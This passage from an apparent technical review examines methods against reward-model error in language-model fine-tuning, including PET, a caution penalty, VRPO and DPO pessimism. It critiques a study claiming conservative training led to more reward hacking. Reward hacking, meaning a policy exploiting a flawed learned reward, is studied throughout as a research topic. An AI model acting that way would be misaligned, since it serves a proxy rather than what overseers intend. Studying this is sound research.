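PET can also limit the damage from approximation error if its pessimism is strong enough. In these experiments, the weight on the prediction loss was 10. If that weight applies to the average loss per comparison, it is just below 10.5, the weight at which PET would start to favour longer responses in the length example. PET would therefore make the linear reward flat, and the policy would stay where it started. This avoids length 4 but also gives up the gain from lengths 1 and 2. The theorem's much larger weight would remove this protection.

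### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that reinforcement learning uses for exploration. They train a small network to predict the features that a reward model computes internally for typical responses. The network predicts these features well for responses like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones. Best-of-$N$ sampling then selects the response with the highest value of

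$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the vector of actual features, $P$ is the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An explorer would seek out large prediction errors, while this "caution" penalty avoids them.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the responses. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at $N=512$.

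| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone peaked at 79.3% at a smaller $N$ and then fell, and the penalty raised accuracy above that peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward worked best, and the penalty mostly replaced the reward with a preference for typical answers rather than correcting it.

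Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a wrong answer that lacked the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward but 996th once they added the penalty. The penalty also does not directly measure uncertainty about the reward. A more powerful predictor reproduced the features more accurately than a lightweight one, but accuracy at the largest $N$ was lower with it (80.2% versus 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that the more powerful predictor also predicted the features of unusual responses too well.

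#### Where the theorem puts the error

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed feature vectors and both rewards are linear. The fitted reward agrees exactly with $r^*$ on a subspace $V$, and $r^*$ depends only on features in $V$, so all of the reward error lies in directions outside $V$. The penalty approximates a response's distance from $V$.

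Suppose the reward error is uncorrelated with $r^*$ and has $\rho^2$ times the variance of $r^*$. Ordinary best-of-$N$ then achieves a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ of the true reward that perfect selection would achieve, or 71% if the two variances are equal. With the penalty, the shortfall stays below a bound that does not depend on $N$. The true reward from perfect selection grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the shortfall as a fraction of that reward approaches zero.

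This explains why ordinary best-of-$N$ would gain less, but not why its accuracy fell in the experiments. In the theorem's setting, it also keeps improving as $N$ grows, only more slowly. Yu and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified abstraction and not a realistic model of language.

The assumption concerns where the error lies, regardless of whether it came from too few comparisons or too small a class. It rules out errors on familiar responses, so it fails in the 70/30 example, where the mistaken preference is such an error. It also fails in the length example. With length as the only feature, lengths 1, 2 and 4 lie on the same line, and the fitted reward is wrong along that line. A linear predictor trained on lengths 1 and 2 would predict the features of a response of length 4 perfectly, so that response would get no penalty.

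#### Unfamiliarity and parameter uncertainty

A more flexible measure of unfamiliarity, such as distance from the compared lengths, can still reveal the problem at length 4. Parameter uncertainty measures how much the fitted reward would change if the developers drew another sample. The fitted reward's standard error at length 4 falls from 0.7 with 100 comparisons to 0.007 with a million. The distance to the nearest compared length is 2 in both cases, because it does not depend on the linear class's assumption about how the reward continues beyond the data.

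The table compares the two signals with unlimited comparisons.

| Choice | Parameter uncertainty | Unfamiliarity | Error of $r^\dagger$ |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Length 4 instead of 0 | None | High | 7.6 too high |
| Length 1 instead of 0 | None | None | 1.1 too low |
| Option 1 instead of option 0, in the 70/30 example | None | None | 5.1 too high |

In the length example, a penalty of more than 1.8 on length 4 would make length 2 the best choice and raise the true reward from $-4$ to 2. No penalty for unfamiliarity would fix the 70/30 example, because annotators have compared both options many times.

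Such a penalty also has a drawback, because it lowers the scores of excellent responses that are unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues similarly consider the chi-squared method of Huang, Block and colleagues too conservative, because it penalizes departures from the base policy whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. They base their own penalty on the reward model's features, which is meant to make it more selective. When they replaced those features with the output of a random network, accuracy at $N=512$ fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength.

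### Less variance around the same wrong reward

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, designed a method specifically for misspecified reward models. Variance-reduced preference optimization, or VRPO, first trains a flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. It then fits the simpler reward model with a loss that has three parts:

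$$\text{usual loss}\;-\;\text{predicted loss on the observed pairs}\;+\;\text{predicted loss on fresh pairs}.$$

The auxiliary model supplies the preference probabilities for both predicted losses, and the reference policy generates the fresh pairs. If the reference policy also generated the observed pairs, the two predicted losses cancel in expectation, so VRPO has the same target as the ordinary fit, which is $r^\dagger$ if the loss is logistic.

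In the sandwich formula for a single prompt, with an accurate auxiliary model, the method changes each comparison's contribution to the gradient from $-(z-s)\Delta\phi$ to $-(z-p^*)\Delta\phi$. This removes the variance due to the random draw of pairs and leaves the variance due to annotators' choices. In the earlier example where only large length differences matter, the standard error would fall by about 7%, but the weight $\eta^\dagger=0.80$ would not change.

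Their theorem on policies uses the same division. Let $R$ be the amount by which a policy's average true reward falls short of the best policy's. For both the ordinary estimate and VRPO, the expected value of $R$ equals its value at the pseudo-true parameters, plus a term proportional to the variance of the estimate and a smaller remainder. VRPO reduces only the variance term.

Even this reduction in variance does not guarantee a better policy, unless the theorem's additional conditions exclude the cases below. Variance lowers the average true reward if the true reward curves downward around $r^\dagger$, as it would around a maximum, but $r^\dagger$ minimizes the prediction loss and need not lie near a maximum of the true reward. In the length example with 1% of reference responses at length 4 and $\beta=0.3$, the policy optimized against $r^\dagger$ has an average true reward of $-3.5$.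 With only 100 comparisons, the random error in the fitted slope raises the average to about $-3.3$, because unusually low slopes help more than unusually high ones hurt. Reducing the variance would therefore make this policy slightly worse. The estimator's bias also affects the average true reward, through a term equal to the bias times the slope of the true reward at $r^\dagger$, which can be as large as the variance term.

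The reported gains are nevertheless large. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT model preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78–81% of the time, and to those of nine baseline methods 53–98% of the time. Ye and colleagues also ran a test with known rewards. They used a sentiment classifier to score continuations of film reviews and drew preferences from the Bradley–Terry model. VRPO's continuations also scored higher than DPO's. They suspect that DPO's reward class was too small, partly because its fitted preference probabilities differed considerably from the true ones. Estimation error or incomplete training could produce the same difference, and they did not vary the number of comparisons to check for estimation error.

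### When conservative training was followed by more hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a stronger penalty in one stage of training can lead to more reward hacking in the next. Their "pessimism" is the penalty strength $\beta$ in DPO, not a worst case over a confidence set. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by DPO on general chat comparisons with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then optimized each version on GSM8K problems against the average of three smaller reward models and measured the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking, the accumulated positive gap between normalized reward and normalized accuracy, rose with $\beta$ from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

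In their conclusion, Sahoo and colleagues explain this by arguing that a high $\beta$ makes the policy less varied, which pushes its responses outside the reward models' training distribution, where the reward models disagree and the policy can exploit them. Their measurements contradict the claim that responses move away from the training data. The average distance of responses from the centre of that data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest $\beta$ to 0.163 at the highest, although disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge the fall in distance and suggest that low diversity interacts with disagreement instead.

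The evidence for the first step is also weak. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, ranged only from 0.81 to 0.82 across the three cases. The paper's proposition states that entropy does not increase with $\beta$, but its proof derives the opposite.

The hacking measure may be unreliable. It divides reward and accuracy by their starting values, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap between the two ratios fell as far as $-3$ million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers. Dividing a later accuracy of 0.36 by a constant of about $10^{-7}$ gives about 3 million. After such a start, almost any correct answer makes the gap hugely negative, and negative gaps don't count toward the measure. The least conservative policy could therefore appear to hack least because of how the researchers scored it.

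The later stage also used a penalty that grew with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their DPO training. Three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a conservative starting point makes later optimization safe, but it does not establish the opposite. It also cannot separate the two reward errors. The reward models were trained on chat preferences, while the true reward was mathematical accuracy, so any number of additional chat comparisons might not have made the learned rewards match the true one.

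### An experiment that would separate the two errors

To separate approximation error from estimation error, researchers would need to know $r^*$, keep the reward class and the comparison distribution fixed, and increase only the number of comparisons. They could draw preferences from the Bradley–Terry model with $r^*$, so that any approximation error must come from the class. They would also need to keep the amount of optimization constant. Best-of-$N$ with a fixed $N$ is convenient for this because it uses only the ranking of responses. With a fixed $\beta$, a change in the scale of the fitted reward also changes how far the policy moves.

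If the loss in true reward levels off as data grow, but stays above the loss of the same procedure with $r^*$, the remaining gap is due to approximation error. In the length example with 1% of reference responses at length 4, best-of-64 sampling has an average true reward of about $-0.85$ whether the reward model is trained on 100 comparisons or a million. With $\ell^2$ added to the reward class, the average approaches 2 with more data. Running the experiment with both classes would test whether the plateau comes from the class rather than the optimizer.

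Researchers could then repeat the experiment with an ensemble, PET or a caution penalty. If the method helps with 1,000 comparisons but not with a million, it was reducing the harm from estimation error. If it still helps with a million, it also protects against approximation error. With neural networks, they would have to confirm that training had converged at each sample size. Because they know $r^*$, they can compute the divergence between true and predicted preferences directly and see whether it has stopped falling.

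None of the experiments described here does all of this. Gao and colleagues came closest. They used a known gold reward and trained proxies of fixed size on several amounts of data, but their labels did not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and more data was still helping. Pukdee and colleagues increased the data around a known projection but did not optimize a policy. The IMDb tests of PET and VRPO used known rewards but did not vary the amount of data. The gains reported for AuxDPO also come from training sets of fixed size.
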